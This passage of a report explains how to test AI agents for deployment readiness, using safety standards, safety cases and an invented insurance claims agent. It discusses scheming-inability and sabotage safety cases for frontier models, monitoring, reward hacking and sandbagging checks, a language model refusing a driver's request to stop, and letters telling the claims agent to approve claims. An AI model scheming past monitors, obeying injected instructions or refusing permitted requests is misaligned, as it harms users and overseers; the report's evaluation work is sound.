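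Suppose customers' documents contain 50 unidentified triggering conditions, each of which occurs in one in 2,000 cases. Together they would affect about ten of the insurer's 400 daily cases. A random sample of 200 original cases would include only about five of the 50 conditions. If preparing the documents by hand removes 45 of the conditions, there is a 61% chance that a demonstration of 200 cases will include none of the remaining five. Running more prepared cases might eventually reveal those five, but it can't reveal the 45 that preparation removes.

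A random sample of original cases can also indicate how much remains undiscovered. A method called the *Good–Turing estimate* uses the number of kinds of failure that have appeared exactly once:

chance that the next case fails in a new way ≈ (kinds of failure seen once) ÷ (cases tested)

If the insurer tests 3,000 original cases and finds six kinds of harmful failure that each appeared only once, about 0.2% of future cases will fail in a way it hasn't seen. If half of those failures were serious overpayments, the overpayments would use up the whole allowance. The estimate holds only while the mix of cases stays similar to the mix in the sample.

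Language models can help generate unusual cases. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (Hodge, Paterson and Alexander, 2026) describes a framework in which one model proposes scenarios for an autonomous system and a second, independent model criticizes them. The framework runs the revised scenarios in simulation, then either varies those that exposed a weakness or tries something new. The insurer could generate strange receipts and letters in the same way. This would widen the search, but the generated cases wouldn't show how often each problem occurs in real claims, and the generating model may share some of the agent's blind spots.

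### Judging the remaining risk and watching for more

After testing, the developer reviews all the evidence and decides whether to recommend release. The argument for that decision belongs in the safety case. In the 2022 edition, ISO added a separate clause on operation that requires developers to keep checking whether their estimate of the remaining risk was right.

Since few customers will report an overpayment, the insurer should have staff recheck a random sample of closed cases against the original documents. Each new kind of error would then inform the search for triggering conditions, and a serious one might require the insurer to stop automatic payments until the vendor fixes it.

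### Language models in vehicles

ISO/PAS 8800 (ISO, 2024) extends ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to AI components in road vehicles. It covers each component's whole life, including safety requirements, training data, testing, and approval after retraining. It excludes hazard analysis because engineers should already have done that for the vehicle.

In *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That*, Feakins, Habli and colleagues (2026) examined what happens when engineers apply ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800 to language models that help control a car. They tested Talk2Drive, an open-source system that transcribes a driver's speech, gives the text to a language model, and turns the model's answer into a command for the vehicle. For each of four models, they spoke 30 commands into a laptop, ten each for highways, intersections and parking.

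| Model | Average total response | Slowest total response | Agreement with keyword rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1.8 seconds | 4.6 seconds | 17 of 30 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.1 seconds | 4.5 seconds | 21 of 30 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3.7 seconds | 5.2 seconds | 18 of 30 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | At least 17.5 seconds | 105 seconds | 19 of 30 |

At 30 mph, a car covers about 80 feet in 1.8 seconds and almost nine-tenths of a mile in 105 seconds. A correct answer can therefore arrive too late to be safe. The same delay would hardly matter for the claims agent, which is one reason to analyze hazards for each use separately. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (2025) also emphasizes that the safety of a deployed system depends heavily on its context.

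Some errors were more revealing than the averages. When the driver said "Stop here please", GPT-3.5 Turbo refused to help. Refusing is often the cautious choice for a chatbot, but refusing to stop a car could cause a crash. In another run, the driver asked to slow down and move to the right lane, but the transcription software returned no text, and Claude Opus 4.5 chose a lane change to the left. The model needed a way to ask for the command again, and the vehicle needed a check that blocked any action without a command.

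The agreement figures don't measure accuracy. When the driver said "Please speed up", the keyword rules selected a left lane change, and all four models matched them. The transcriptions also differed between runs, so the models didn't receive identical text. Feakins and colleagues claim to show that these failures can occur, not how often they would occur on the road. Newer models may well be faster and more accurate.

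The study also found gaps in the standards. ISO/PAS 8800 has only a few short sections on value alignment, which means making a system's behavior fit human values and the intent behind its use. One suggested measure is to specify those values. A carmaker might do this through written instructions to the model, but Feakins and colleagues consider this untested in safety-critical settings. Another is to train the model further, which usually requires resources that only its developer has. A carmaker that buys a general-purpose model also doesn't control the training data, so it can't follow the model's development from start to finish as it could with one built for the car.

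*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) points out that ISO/PAS 8800 assumes engineers have already translated the acceptable risk for a vehicle into error rates for its AI components, and that they haven't done this for cars that drive themselves but may ask a person to take over. The insurer would face a similar problem. It knows how many serious overpayments it can accept, but the vendor needs to know how often the document reader may misread an amount.

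### How well the method transfers

The idea behind SOTIF has already drawn interest outside the car industry. ISO is drafting a version for earth-moving machinery, and the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) called the approach particularly relevant to general-purpose AI, though it said extending such methods needs more work. *What's Really Different with AI?* (Nolte, Salem et al., 2025) argues that much of the difficulty in proving automated vehicles safe comes from the open world they drive in, whether or not they use AI. An insurance office that accepts documents from anyone has a similar problem.

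Driving has a major advantage in measurement, however. Engineers can count the distance a car covers and compare its record with human crash statistics. In one example in ISO 21448, an automatic braking system must not brake without reason more often than human drivers cause rear-end collisions. The distance the developer must drive without such an event is

−ln(*α*) ÷ *A*

where *A* is the acceptable rate and *α* is the accepted chance of passing a system that doesn't meet it. If human drivers caused one such collision per million kilometers, a 5% chance of error would require about three million kilometers.

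Many uses of AI have no comparable unit or baseline. The developer of an assistant that gives medical advice can count conversations but rarely learns who followed the advice or what happened to them. ISO 21448 partly addresses this by also allowing qualitative criteria, such as reducing risk as far as reasonably practicable. Even for driving, Betschinske and colleagues report no broad agreement on how much testing is enough, and they found substantial shortcomings in all ten approaches they reviewed for reducing the required distance. The insurer is better placed than the medical developer because it can count claims and audit its employees' past decisions for a baseline. Where no baseline exists, a developer can still search for triggering conditions but will struggle to show that the remaining risk is low enough.

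Attacks are harder to assess. ISO 21448 excludes cybersecurity threats and deliberate abuse, which carmakers handle under other standards, and its calculations depend on triggers occurring at a fairly stable rate. A letter that fools the claims agent might appear once in 100,000 cases until a dishonest customer shares it online, and then appear every day. The insurer should assume that such a letter will arrive and ask how much damage it could do.

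Blocking harmful actions from outside the agent is the best available response, because it works regardless of how often people attack. Doshi and colleagues built a formal model of their calendar agent and checked every sequence of actions up to a set length. They quickly found ways for private data to leak when the model had no rules for blocking actions, and found none once they added the rules. They had not yet built the software to enforce these rules in a real agent. Rules like these also can't settle questions of judgment, such as whether a receipt is genuine.

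Frequent model updates create another difficulty, because a new model may fix old weaknesses and introduce others. Research on this is still limited. *Beyond Component Testing* (Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues, 2026) classified 262 papers on validating AI agents and similar systems, and only 14 mainly concerned whether results remain valid over time. ISO/PAS 8800 includes validation and approval after retraining. The insurer can also keep every triggering condition it finds as a test to repeat whenever the vendor changes the model. Those tests would catch known problems that return, but the insurer would still need a fresh sample of original cases to look for new problems.

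## Arguing for readiness and withdrawing support in stages

The insurer in the invented example needs more than test results and a list of hazards to decide whether to let the agent pay customers. Someone has to explain why the evidence justifies that decision, and a safety case sets out the explanation so that others can challenge it. If the evidence supports only limited use, the insurer can release the agent in stages and remove support as it learns how the agent performs without that support.

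### How a safety case is built

The British nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, and industries from carmaking to healthcare have since adopted them (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*). The basic parts of a safety case are claims, evidence and arguments. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines a *claim* as a statement that is either true or false. *Evidence* is the test results and other facts that support the claim, and an *argument* is the reasoning that connects the two.

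The argument is the easiest part to leave out. An insurer might claim that an agent reads receipts correctly and cite a test score of 98%. The insurer still needs an argument for why that score applies to customers' receipts, for example that staff drew the test set at random from last year's claims. Feakins and colleagues point to a published template for frontier AI that puts evidence directly beneath the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattack, with no argument in between.

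Engineers usually start with a top claim about the whole system and state its context, such as the ODD and the software version. They divide the top claim into sub-claims until each is narrow enough to support with evidence. They also record their assumptions and search for *defeaters*, which are reasons to doubt a claim or the argument for it.

Work on the readiness argument should begin early. Loba and colleagues recommend that engineers write a preliminary argument after reviewing the requirements, an interim one after the initial design and first tests, and an operational one before the system enters service. Engineers who collect evidence first tend to build the argument around whatever they have, a bias that Loba and colleagues link to severe incidents in aviation. A vendor whose demonstration scored 94% would likewise be tempted to build its argument around that result.

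### What UL 4600 adds

UL 4600 is a safety standard for vehicles and other products that operate without human intervention. It lists topics that a safety case must address (UL, *Intent and key principles*) and gives criteria for assessing the case without dictating its form (*Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard*). It also requires developers to keep checking the case after release.

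They do this with *safety performance indicators*. Each indicator compares a measurement with a threshold and is tied to a particular claim (Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues, 2024, *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators*). If the measurement crosses the threshold, the claim is false. For the claims agent, one indicator could be the rate of serious overpayments that staff find when they recheck closed cases, with a threshold of one in 1,000.

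That is a *lagging* indicator, because it counts harm that has already happened. A *leading* indicator gives warning beforehand. For example, the insurer could track how often the automatic checker rejects the agent's first decision, since a rise might mean the agent is handling a new kind of document badly. UL 4600 doesn't allow developers to rely on lagging indicators alone. It also strongly recommends comparing the predictions of leading indicators with later results, so that developers can correct the ones that predict badly.

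When a measurement crosses its threshold, the developer looks for the cause and may need to restrict the system immediately. For vehicles, Ratiu and colleagues give examples ranging from lowering speeds and shrinking the operating area to grounding the whole fleet.

A large safety case has too many claims to monitor them all, and a claim can be false even when its indicator looks normal. Ratiu and colleagues therefore suggest monitoring the indicators themselves. If the insurer finds a serious overpayment when every leading indicator looked normal, it needs to fix the error and find a better indicator.

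### The claims agent's case in outline

In the invented example, the insurer's top claim is that the agent settles at least 95% of cases correctly and overpays by more than $500 in no more than one case in 1,000. The claim applies only inside the agent's operational design domain (ODD) and with only the support that will be deployed with it.

| Sub-claim | Evidence needed | Assumption | Possible defeater |
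|---|---|---|---|
| The agent settles at least 95% of cases correctly | The product's own configuration, run on a random sample of original cases | Future cases resemble the sample | A storm increases the share of photographs |
| Serious overpayments stay within the limit | About 3,000 cases with no operator and no such overpayment | Staff recognize an overpayment when they see one | Staff check the amount against the same misread text |
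| Cases outside the ODD reach staff | Test cases that break each condition | Staff have time to respond | The queue grows beyond its limit |
| The case remains valid after release | Indicators, and new tests after each update | The vendor announces every change | The vendor's supplier changes the model without notice |

The last defeater is a common problem for companies that build on someone else's model. Lee and colleagues note that a supplier may update a model outside the system owner's control, so the owner can't assume the configuration it tested still exists.

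Suppose the vendor offers its demonstration as evidence for the first two sub-claims, since the agent closed 94% of 200 cases correctly and made no serious overpayments. The 94% is slightly below the target. More importantly, the agent had an operator and hand-prepared documents, while the top claim is about an agent with neither. The demonstration supports that claim only if the agent would have done as well without this help. The insurer's own tests contradict this premise, because success fell to 72% with original documents and no operator. The operator's log also lists five serious overpayments that the agent had tried to make.

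The argument for readiness therefore fails, and the vendor has to improve the product. Running more supervised cases wouldn't help, because even 10,000 without a serious overpayment would support only a claim about how the product performs under supervision.

Carmakers face a version of this problem with ISO 26262, a safety standard that rates hazards partly by *controllability*, the driver's ability to avoid harm by reacting in time. In *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles*, Shinde, Hajieghrary and colleagues (2026) point out that this assumes an attentive driver, so engineers can't apply the ratings directly to a car without one. They propose rating the car's own ability to reach a safe state instead. They also distinguish what a fallback can do by design from what it can achieve in a particular place, since a car designed to pull onto the shoulder can't if the shoulder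 is blocked.

The claims agent's fallback is to pass a case to staff, who must respond within two working days. Staff may meet that deadline in an ordinary week but miss it after a flood, so the insurer needs evidence from both situations.

Shinde and colleagues accept a rating only if it comes with the conditions, the definition of failure, the sample size and the lower confidence bound. Requiring the lower bound would stop the insurer from accepting a narrow pass. If an improved agent settled 194 of 200 original cases correctly (97%), the lower 95% confidence bound would be about 94%, still below the target.

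### Safety cases for frontier AI

Researchers began adapting safety cases to the most capable AI models in 2024. An early framework, *Safety Cases* (2024), groups the possible arguments into four kinds:

- **Inability:** the system can't cause the harm.
- **Control:** safeguards would stop it.
- **Trustworthiness:** it would behave well even if it could cause harm.
- **Deference:** a trustworthy AI adviser judges it safe.

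Later that year, *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) said it was still largely unclear what such cases would look like. AISI made safety cases a research topic, and its researchers helped outline cases for particular risks, such as cyberattacks.

Google DeepMind published one of the most explicit examples in 2025, arguing that Gemini 2.5 Pro couldn't cause severe harm by covertly pursuing goals its developers didn't intend. According to the argument, a model would need both exceptional stealth and an understanding of its own situation to do this, and tests suggested that Gemini lacked at least one.

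Six outside reviewers then spent about four person-months on the case. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett and colleagues (2026) praised the case's clear structure but couldn't tell whether "AI model" meant the model alone or also its scaffold, memory and tools. Without that boundary, nobody can judge whether the tests covered the system that people would use. The reviewers also couldn't establish whether DeepMind had relied on the case in deciding to deploy Gemini.

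The reviewers also disputed the premise that severe harm requires exceptional stealth. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disrupted 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012, a software error at the trading firm Knight Capital sent mistaken orders for 45 minutes and caused losses of more than $460 million. Neither incident involved concealment, so access and weak controls can be enough for severe harm. A model that deliberately caused harm might still need stealth to get past people looking for it.

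The reviewers found moderate support for the claim that Gemini did poorly on DeepMind's stealth tests, but only weak support for the claim that it would lack stealth abilities in deployment. Better tools or more context in deployment could bring out abilities that the tests missed.

Anthropic tried a broader argument for Claude Opus 4. *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* (Bowman, 2025) describes three independent arguments the company first planned to make: that the model couldn't commit catastrophic sabotage, that it didn't intend to, and that Anthropic would stop it if it tried. None was strong enough alone. Unmonitored models could already do some harm, Anthropic couldn't rule out rare lapses in behavior, and it hadn't finished its monitoring infrastructure.

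The team instead identified nine pathways to catastrophe and argued that each was unlikely by combining a few dozen smaller claims. The work took six months, much of it spent finding out who would notice a given problem and how quickly they would respond. The team also found that an overlooked setting for file permissions mattered to two or three of the pathways. Anthropic published the 60-page result as a "risk report", because "safety case" suggests a level of rigor that Bowman thinks AI safety hasn't reached.

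By 2026, this form of argument had become more established. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) set out numbered claims and sub-claims, followed by their limitations. Some claims were modest, for example that catastrophic harm from one kind of undetected misalignment is "somewhat likely to be mitigated". In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning can continue. OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that matching the rigor of aviation or nuclear power would be hard.

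### The objection that safety cases invite confirmation bias

The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt argues that writing a safety case encourages researchers to look for reasons a model is safe. In *Focus transparency on risk reports not safety cases*, Greenblatt adds that a company would probably proceed even if it couldn't make a good case, and would want the document to make the company look as good as possible. Greenblatt prefers reports that collect the strongest evidence for and against risk, with comments from outsiders who have no financial conflict of interest.

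The main counterargument concerns the burden of proof. When evidence is scarce, a risk report may conclude that nobody has found compelling evidence of danger. That sounds like permission to continue, whereas a failed safety case sounds like a reason to stop. Greenblatt agrees that developers should bear the burden of proof, but expects the emphasis on safety cases to produce bad ones and doubts that a bad case would lead to strong action. Greenblatt would still accept a safety case inside a risk report, where others could criticize it.

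Feakins and colleagues also worry about documents that merely confirm a decision, a problem safety engineers call "paper safety". They blame the practice of writing the safety case after development. They think a proper case requires engineers to collect evidence about risk from the start and use it to change the design along the way. This would reduce the bias, but engineers who have spent years on a system may still be reluctant to conclude that it is unsafe.

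Outside review deals with that problem more directly. Barrett and colleagues set out to show that the system was unsafe, and wrote *counter-cases*, structured arguments against the main claims. Anthropic had an internal team and METR review its report. Both disagreed with some details but accepted its conclusion that the risk was very low. In April 2026, Anthropic also authorized its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the company's directors, to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers.

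Review can expose a weak argument, but it doesn't require a company to stop, so Greenblatt's objection still applies when the company that writes the case also makes the decision. The insurer is in a better position because it can refuse to buy. It should have someone outside the project write a counter-case, and it should set the conditions for each stage before seeing any results.

### Removing support in stages

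Suppose the vendor improves the agent until it meets the accuracy target on past cases. The insurer then plans four stages:

| Stage | Support removed | Exposure | What the insurer must observe | What sends the agent back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Shadow | Prepared documents, operator | No payments; staff decide every case | 3,000 cases with no serious overpayment requested; lower confidence bound on accuracy of at least 95% | One such request, or accuracy below the bound |
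| 2. Approval | Staff's separate decision on each case | 40 cases a day; an employee approves each payment | 800 cases with correct payments and handovers; accuracy close to stage 1 | A duplicate payment, a payment to the wrong account or a lost case |
| 3. Small payments | Approval of payments up to $500 | 100 cases a day | 3,000 cases; accuracy of at least 95% in rechecks | Accuracy below 95%, or a surge in suspicious claims just under $500 |
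| 4. Full use | Approval of larger payments | 400 cases a day, $300,000 a day | Indicators within their limits | Four serious overpayments in a batch of 1,000 cases |

If the agent gets a new model, it returns to stage 1 from any later stage. Otherwise, it goes back one stage when it fails, or back to the vendor if it fails at stage 1.

In the shadow stage, the agent works without help on the same live cases as the staff, who make their own decisions without seeing its answers. The agent's mistakes don't lead to wrong payments, because the insurer can let it finish each case and then discard its decision. A safety driver in a robotaxi, by contrast, has to intervene before the car hits something, so nobody can see what the car would have done.

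Other parts of the product need to be tested in real use. In stage 1, the agent makes no payments, so a fault that pays customers twice would not appear. Customers also deal only with staff, so dishonest ones have no chance to learn what fools the agent. Stages 2 and 3 let the insurer watch for these problems while limiting the damage.

In stage 3, the agent can't overpay by more than $500 when the whole payment is $500 or less. That makes the stage fairly safe, but even 3,000 successful small payments provide no direct evidence about serious overpayments. The evidence for removing approval from larger payments has to come from stages 1 and 2, where the agent's decisions on those payments were recorded before any employee corrected them.

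AI developers also vary their safeguards by stage. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, describes isolated environments during research, alignment tests and close monitoring during internal use, and protections against misuse after release.

### How many cases a stage needs

For 95% confidence, the rule of three requires about 3,000 independent cases without a serious overpayment. At 400 cases a day, the shadow stage would take eight working days. But claims from those eight days may not be independent, since one storm or one group of fraudsters could produce hundreds of similar cases. The insurer should spread the test over a longer period or add past cases from other seasons.

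A good agent can also fail this test by chance. An agent that makes one serious overpayment in 5,000 cases, five times better than required, would have only a 55% chance of getting through 3,000 cases without one (0.9998³⁰⁰⁰). The insurer could instead plan a test of about 4,750 cases and allow one serious overpayment. That test provides the same confidence, and the good agent would pass it about 75% of the time.

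The insurer has to choose between these tests in advance. Suppose it runs 3,000 cases, finds one serious overpayment, and only then decides to extend the test to 4,750. An agent exactly at the limit would now have two ways to pass, so its chance of passing would rise from 5% to about 7.6%, and each further extension would raise it again.

The limit allows an average of one serious overpayment per 1,000 cases, so a single one after release doesn't prove that the agent has exceeded it. An agent at the limit would produce four or more in a batch of 1,000 only about 2% of the time, while an agent at five times the limit would do so about 73% of the time. The threshold in stage 4 therefore causes few false alarms and catches a large deterioration quickly. To apply it, staff would have to recheck every payment above $500 after it went out, since only those can be serious overpayments. To detect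 a smaller deterioration, the insurer also needs a running total over several months.

### How far earlier evidence counts

Repeating every test at each stage is expensive, so an evaluator will want to reuse earlier results. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) offers a cautious way to do this. Its example is an automated vehicle that has driven in a city in winter without failing and will now drive there in summer.

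An ordinary Bayesian calculation starts with a precise *prior*, the assessor's beliefs before seeing the evidence, which is hard to justify for rare failures. *Conservative Bayesian inference* asks the assessor for only a few beliefs and considers every prior that fits them. It then reports the lowest confidence that any of those priors would give after the evidence:

*C* = lowest value of Pr(*X*₂ ≤ *p* | no failures in *n*₁ old and *n*₂ new scenarios)

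Here *X*₂ is the chance of failure per scenario in the new setting, and *p* is the highest acceptable value. A scenario is a short sequence of driving events. The example uses these inputs:

| Input | Value |
|---|---|
| Confidence, for each setting, that the failure rate is at most one in 10,000 | 80% |
| Confidence that the new setting is no worse than the old | 90% |
| Highest acceptable failure rate in the new setting | One in 1,000 |
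| Failure-free scenarios in the old setting | Up to 1,000 |
| Failure-free scenarios in the new setting | Up to 500 |

The 90% reflects milder conditions in summer, when 9% of scenarios are adverse, compared with 14% in winter. With these inputs, 1,000 failure-free scenarios in winter replaced about 120 in summer. The winter evidence was worth roughly an eighth as much as summer evidence, even though the assessor was fairly sure that summer was no harder.

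Adding more winter driving brings diminishing returns because of the worst-case prior. The assessor starts with a 20% doubt that the summer failure rate is low enough and a 10% doubt that summer is no worse than winter. Half of the first doubt can therefore rest on the possibility that the car is safe in winter but unsafe in summer, and no amount of safe winter driving counts against that possibility.

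Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues don't apply their method to the removal of support, so its use here is an inference. Taking away an operator usually makes the setting worse, and an assessor could rarely be 90% confident of the opposite. If that confidence fell to 80% with the other inputs unchanged, the entire 20% doubt could be that the system is safe only in the old setting, and the old evidence would add nothing. The evaluator should therefore discount the earlier evidence more steeply than in the driving example, and should often set it aside.

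The insurer should not use the method for serious overpayments, because the five that the operator prevented are strong evidence that running without the operator is worse. The method also assumes that the system stays the same while its surroundings change. Removing the operator breaks this assumption if the operator counts as part of the system.

Evidence carries over better from a harder setting to an easier one. Results from the shadow stage, where nobody helps the agent, are a reasonable basis for stage 2, where an employee approves each payment. The insurer still has to check that the approval step doesn't introduce mistakes, as remote advice did when a Waymo car passed a school bus.

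### Keeping the operator

The insurer could also keep the operator and buy a supervised service. The operator would then be part of the system, and the top claim would have to specify how many cases each operator handles. The demonstration would become more relevant, although the insurer would still have to repeat it with original documents.

This choice requires staff time for as long as the system runs. The operator stepped in on 40 of the 200 demonstration cases, or 20%. At that rate, a larger insurer with 10,000 claims a month would need staff for 2,000 interventions. At 12 minutes each, these would take 400 hours a month, the work of two and a half full-time employees. The operator also has to watch every case to know when to step in. At three minutes per case, watching would take another 500 hours a month.

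Even these figures may be too low, because the hand-prepared documents prevented some errors that an operator would otherwise have to correct. Demand will also vary, and a storm could double the workload in the same week that several operators are dealing with damage to their own homes.

The insurer must also test the operator's reliability. Its limit requires the operator to catch 96% of serious overpayments. The operator in the demonstration stopped all five, but someone who catches only 55% would have a 5% chance of doing the same (0.55⁵).

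People may also do worse in routine work than in a demonstration. Barrett and colleagues criticize DeepMind's reliance on human oversight partly because reviewers can become tired of alerts, trust the machine too readily, or receive more output than they can check. The insurer should therefore test operators with planted errors, as it would test a payment reviewer, including during late shifts and busy weeks. If operators catch too few, it could lower the limit on what the agent may pay or give each operator fewer cases, which would raise the cost again.

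## Reporting scaffolding and conditions with an evaluation result

The insurer in the invented example could correct the vendor's 94% because it had the operator's log, the saved states and the customers' original documents. Most readers of an evaluation result have only the report that comes with it. Several organizations have published guidance on what to put in such a report, but most of it concerns what a model can do at its best, so a report can follow it closely and still leave out what a buyer needs to judge readiness.

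### What current guidance asks evaluators to disclose

OpenAI's May 2026 playbook lists six things to disclose about a test of an agent: the claim, the content of the evaluation, the tested system, the budget, the elicitation methods, and the validity checks. Drawing on their App Store run and a survey of similar tests, Kapoor and colleagues recommend that evaluators define what they are measuring, document interventions, analyze and release logs, monitor runs as they happen, do dry runs first, and report costs. Almost every published test they surveyed lacked a defined measure, a record of interventions, public logs, or a joint account of cost and capability.

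The most detailed list covers a narrower subject, benchmark tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) sets out 28 criteria for reporting these tests. A grader gives each criterion one point, half a point or nothing. Information counts only if it appears in the developer's own report, so that readers have the evidence in one place. The list is version 1, and McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues expect to revise it. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compares three developers' reports with the criteria, partly to find out which criteria developers may struggle to meet.

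| Item | OpenAI | Kapoor and colleagues | McCaslin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | Comparison, capability ceiling or safeguard test | Capability measured, and what follows from a success | Capability, threat, and scores that would rule it in or out |
| System | Model, reasoning setting, tools, harness, safeguards | No separate item | Exact model version, active safeguards |
| Elicitation | Harness choices, and how well the test reflects the claim | No separate item | Techniques used |
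| Cost | Tokens, attempts, time, money, cost per success | Cost alongside capability | No separate item |
| Repeated runs | Attempts and retries | Success per dollar or over many attempts, where feasible | Number of runs, average or best score, uncertainty |
| Interventions | No separate item | When, why and how people stepped in | No separate item |
| Other conditions | No separate item | No separate item | Results with parts removed or conditions changed |
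| Validity | Reward hacking, contamination, refusals, deliberate underperformance | Analysis and release of logs | Grading method, quality control, human baseline |

Other guidance deals more with how to run an evaluation. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), from an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum, describes how AI developers test for dangerous capabilities. It recommends proper elicitation, consistent protocols, suitable baselines and an analysis that allows for statistical uncertainty. It doesn't cover third-party assessments or monitoring after release.

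In January 2026, the U.S. National Institute of Standards and Technology released a draft guide, NIST AI 800-2, for public comment until the end of March. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the draft covers only automated benchmarks, including tests of agents. *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* (Smith, 2026) reports that the draft recommends that evaluators report confidence intervals or standard errors and avoid generalizing a result beyond its intended scope.

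In July, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government AI institutes, built on the NIST draft with *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). The guide advises evaluators to reproduce the conditions of real use as far as practical, and to record any change they make to their methods between runs, the reason for it and its effect. It leaves tests of agents to other documents.

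According to the same guide, the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. *External validity* means that a result holds outside the test, which would in principle rule out relying on support that the product will lack. But the term doesn't specify which facts an evaluator should report.

### What a readiness report also needs

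The vendor in the invented example could answer all six of OpenAI's items honestly without mentioning the operator. It could say that it was estimating a capability ceiling, describe the 200 cases, name the model and harness, give the budget, explain its prompts, and report that it found no reward hacking. OpenAI also asks how closely a test reflects the claim, but hand-prepared documents would not be a flaw in a test of what an agent can do at its best.

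Only Kapoor and colleagues explicitly ask for a record of interventions, and even a careful record can be hard to interpret once it is summarized. Their abstract accurately mentions "only a single avoidable manual intervention", but a reader may not realize that people stepped in five times. A company considering unattended use would want the total number of interventions, the rate per task, and an estimate of how the run would have ended without help.

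STREAM comes closest to calling for results with support removed, because one of its criteria covers *ablations*, tests in which the evaluator removes part of the setup. But an evaluator could satisfy that criterion by removing a tool that every customer will have. A readiness report needs results with only the support that customers will have, so the evaluator has to state what the deployed product will include.

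A report should also distinguish conditions the system failed in from conditions nobody tested. Hollek and colleagues let reviewers mark each criterion as passed, failed or impossible to determine. They also ask a subject expert to list the gaps in coverage. Otherwise, readers could easily mistake a blank entry for a pass.

The part people will play in the deployed system matters too. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) recommends qualifying each claim by whether the AI will assist a person or work alone. An agent that is right 90% of the time might be adequate as an assistant but not on its own. NIST has begun to address joint work between people and AI in *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), which seeks comments on a draft about *uplift*, the improvement in what people can do with AI's help.

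If reviewers are part of the product, the report needs to include their accuracy as well as the agent's. Xue and colleagues assumed that reviewers were 90% accurate, and under that assumption no division of work between agent and reviewer was more than 90% reliable. A vendor relying on such reviewers probably couldn't keep a promise to meet the insurer's 95% target.

Results also go out of date. The Box Commons' *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026) praises the draft for treating scaffolds and agent budgets as settings that affect a result, but objects that the draft does not specify how often to repeat an evaluation or which changes should trigger a new one. The organization points out that insurers already use evaluation results to price liability cover for companies that operate AI, so an outdated result could affect decisions long after the test.

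### A proposed report form

The form below is a proposal based on this guidance and on practice in automated driving, and no standards body has adopted it. It keeps the items that apply to any evaluation and adds those that matter for readiness.

| Field | What to report | Main source of the idea |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The kind of claim, its target, and whether the result supports it | OpenAI |
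| Exact system | Versions and settings of the model, scaffold and tools, and any permanent human role | OpenAI, McCaslin and colleagues |
| Support inventory | Each item of support, marked as shipped or test-only | New |
| ODD | Permitted conditions, how the evaluator checked them, and which ones nobody tested | Driving standards, Hollek and colleagues |
| Results | Successes and serious errors with full, shipped and minimal support | McCaslin and colleagues, extended |
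| Interventions | Number by type, rate per case, and outcomes without help | Kapoor and colleagues, extended |
| Triggering conditions | Circumstances known to cause harmful failures | ISO 21448 |
| Cost per success | Computing, staff time and the cost of failures | OpenAI, extended |
| Run selection | How the evaluator chose the cases, the number of attempts, and any excluded runs | McCaslin and colleagues |
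| Differences from deployment | Everything else that will change in use | International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science |
| Lapse | The date or change after which the result no longer counts | The Box Commons, UL 4600 |

*Full support* is everything present in the demonstration, and *minimal support* is the least the system needs to attempt the task. A buyer can use the minimal result to judge how much performance depends on the rest of the shipped support, which matters if a checker breaks or the vendor replaces it.

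The evaluator should set the rule for excluding runs before testing, along with the claim and the ODD. STREAM similarly asks developers to say whether they chose their score thresholds before or after running the evaluation.

### The form for the claims agent

The completed form for the invented claims agent reads as follows. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals.

| Field | Invented entry |
|---|---|
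| Claim | Readiness. Inside the ODD, the product settles at least 95% of cases correctly and overpays by more than $500 in at most one case in 1,000. **The evidence supports neither part.** |
| Exact system | Claims agent 3.1 with its October 2026 model, document reader, policy lookup, payment software and automatic checker. Up to three attempts per decision. |
| Support inventory | Shipped: prompts, tools, case notes, retries, checker, budget, permissions. Test-only: hand-prepared documents, operator. |
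| ODD | Household claims up to $2,000 in English or Spanish with legible details, plus the other agreed limits. The payment software refused $2,001, the agent couldn't open a website, and a French receipt reached staff. Not tested: a full day of 400 cases. |
| Results | Full support: **94%** (90–97%). Shipped support: **72%** (65–78%). Minimal support, without the checker: **50%** (43–57%). |
| Interventions | 40 in 200 cases: 14 corrections, 9 answers to questions, 6 restarts, 6 precautions and 5 stopped overpayments of more than $500. In replays without help, the agent got 10 of the 40 cases right. |
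| Triggering conditions | Blurred digits, letters that tell the agent to approve a claim, receipts in foreign currencies. |
| Cost per success | $1.39 in computing with shipped support, or about $40 including the cost of wrong decisions. |
| Run selection | 200 past cases, with one run per case in each configuration and no runs excluded. No run used an old decision letter. |
| Differences from deployment | The cases were closed before the test, so customers couldn't adapt to the agent. They include no storm. |
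| Lapse | Any change to the model, prompts, document reader or checker; a month in which photographs exceed 30% of cases; otherwise June 1, 2027. |

At 400 cases a day, the agent would make 24 wrong decisions daily with a 94% success rate and 112 with a 72% success rate. If the vendor reported only the full-support result, the insurer would discover this difference after buying the agent.

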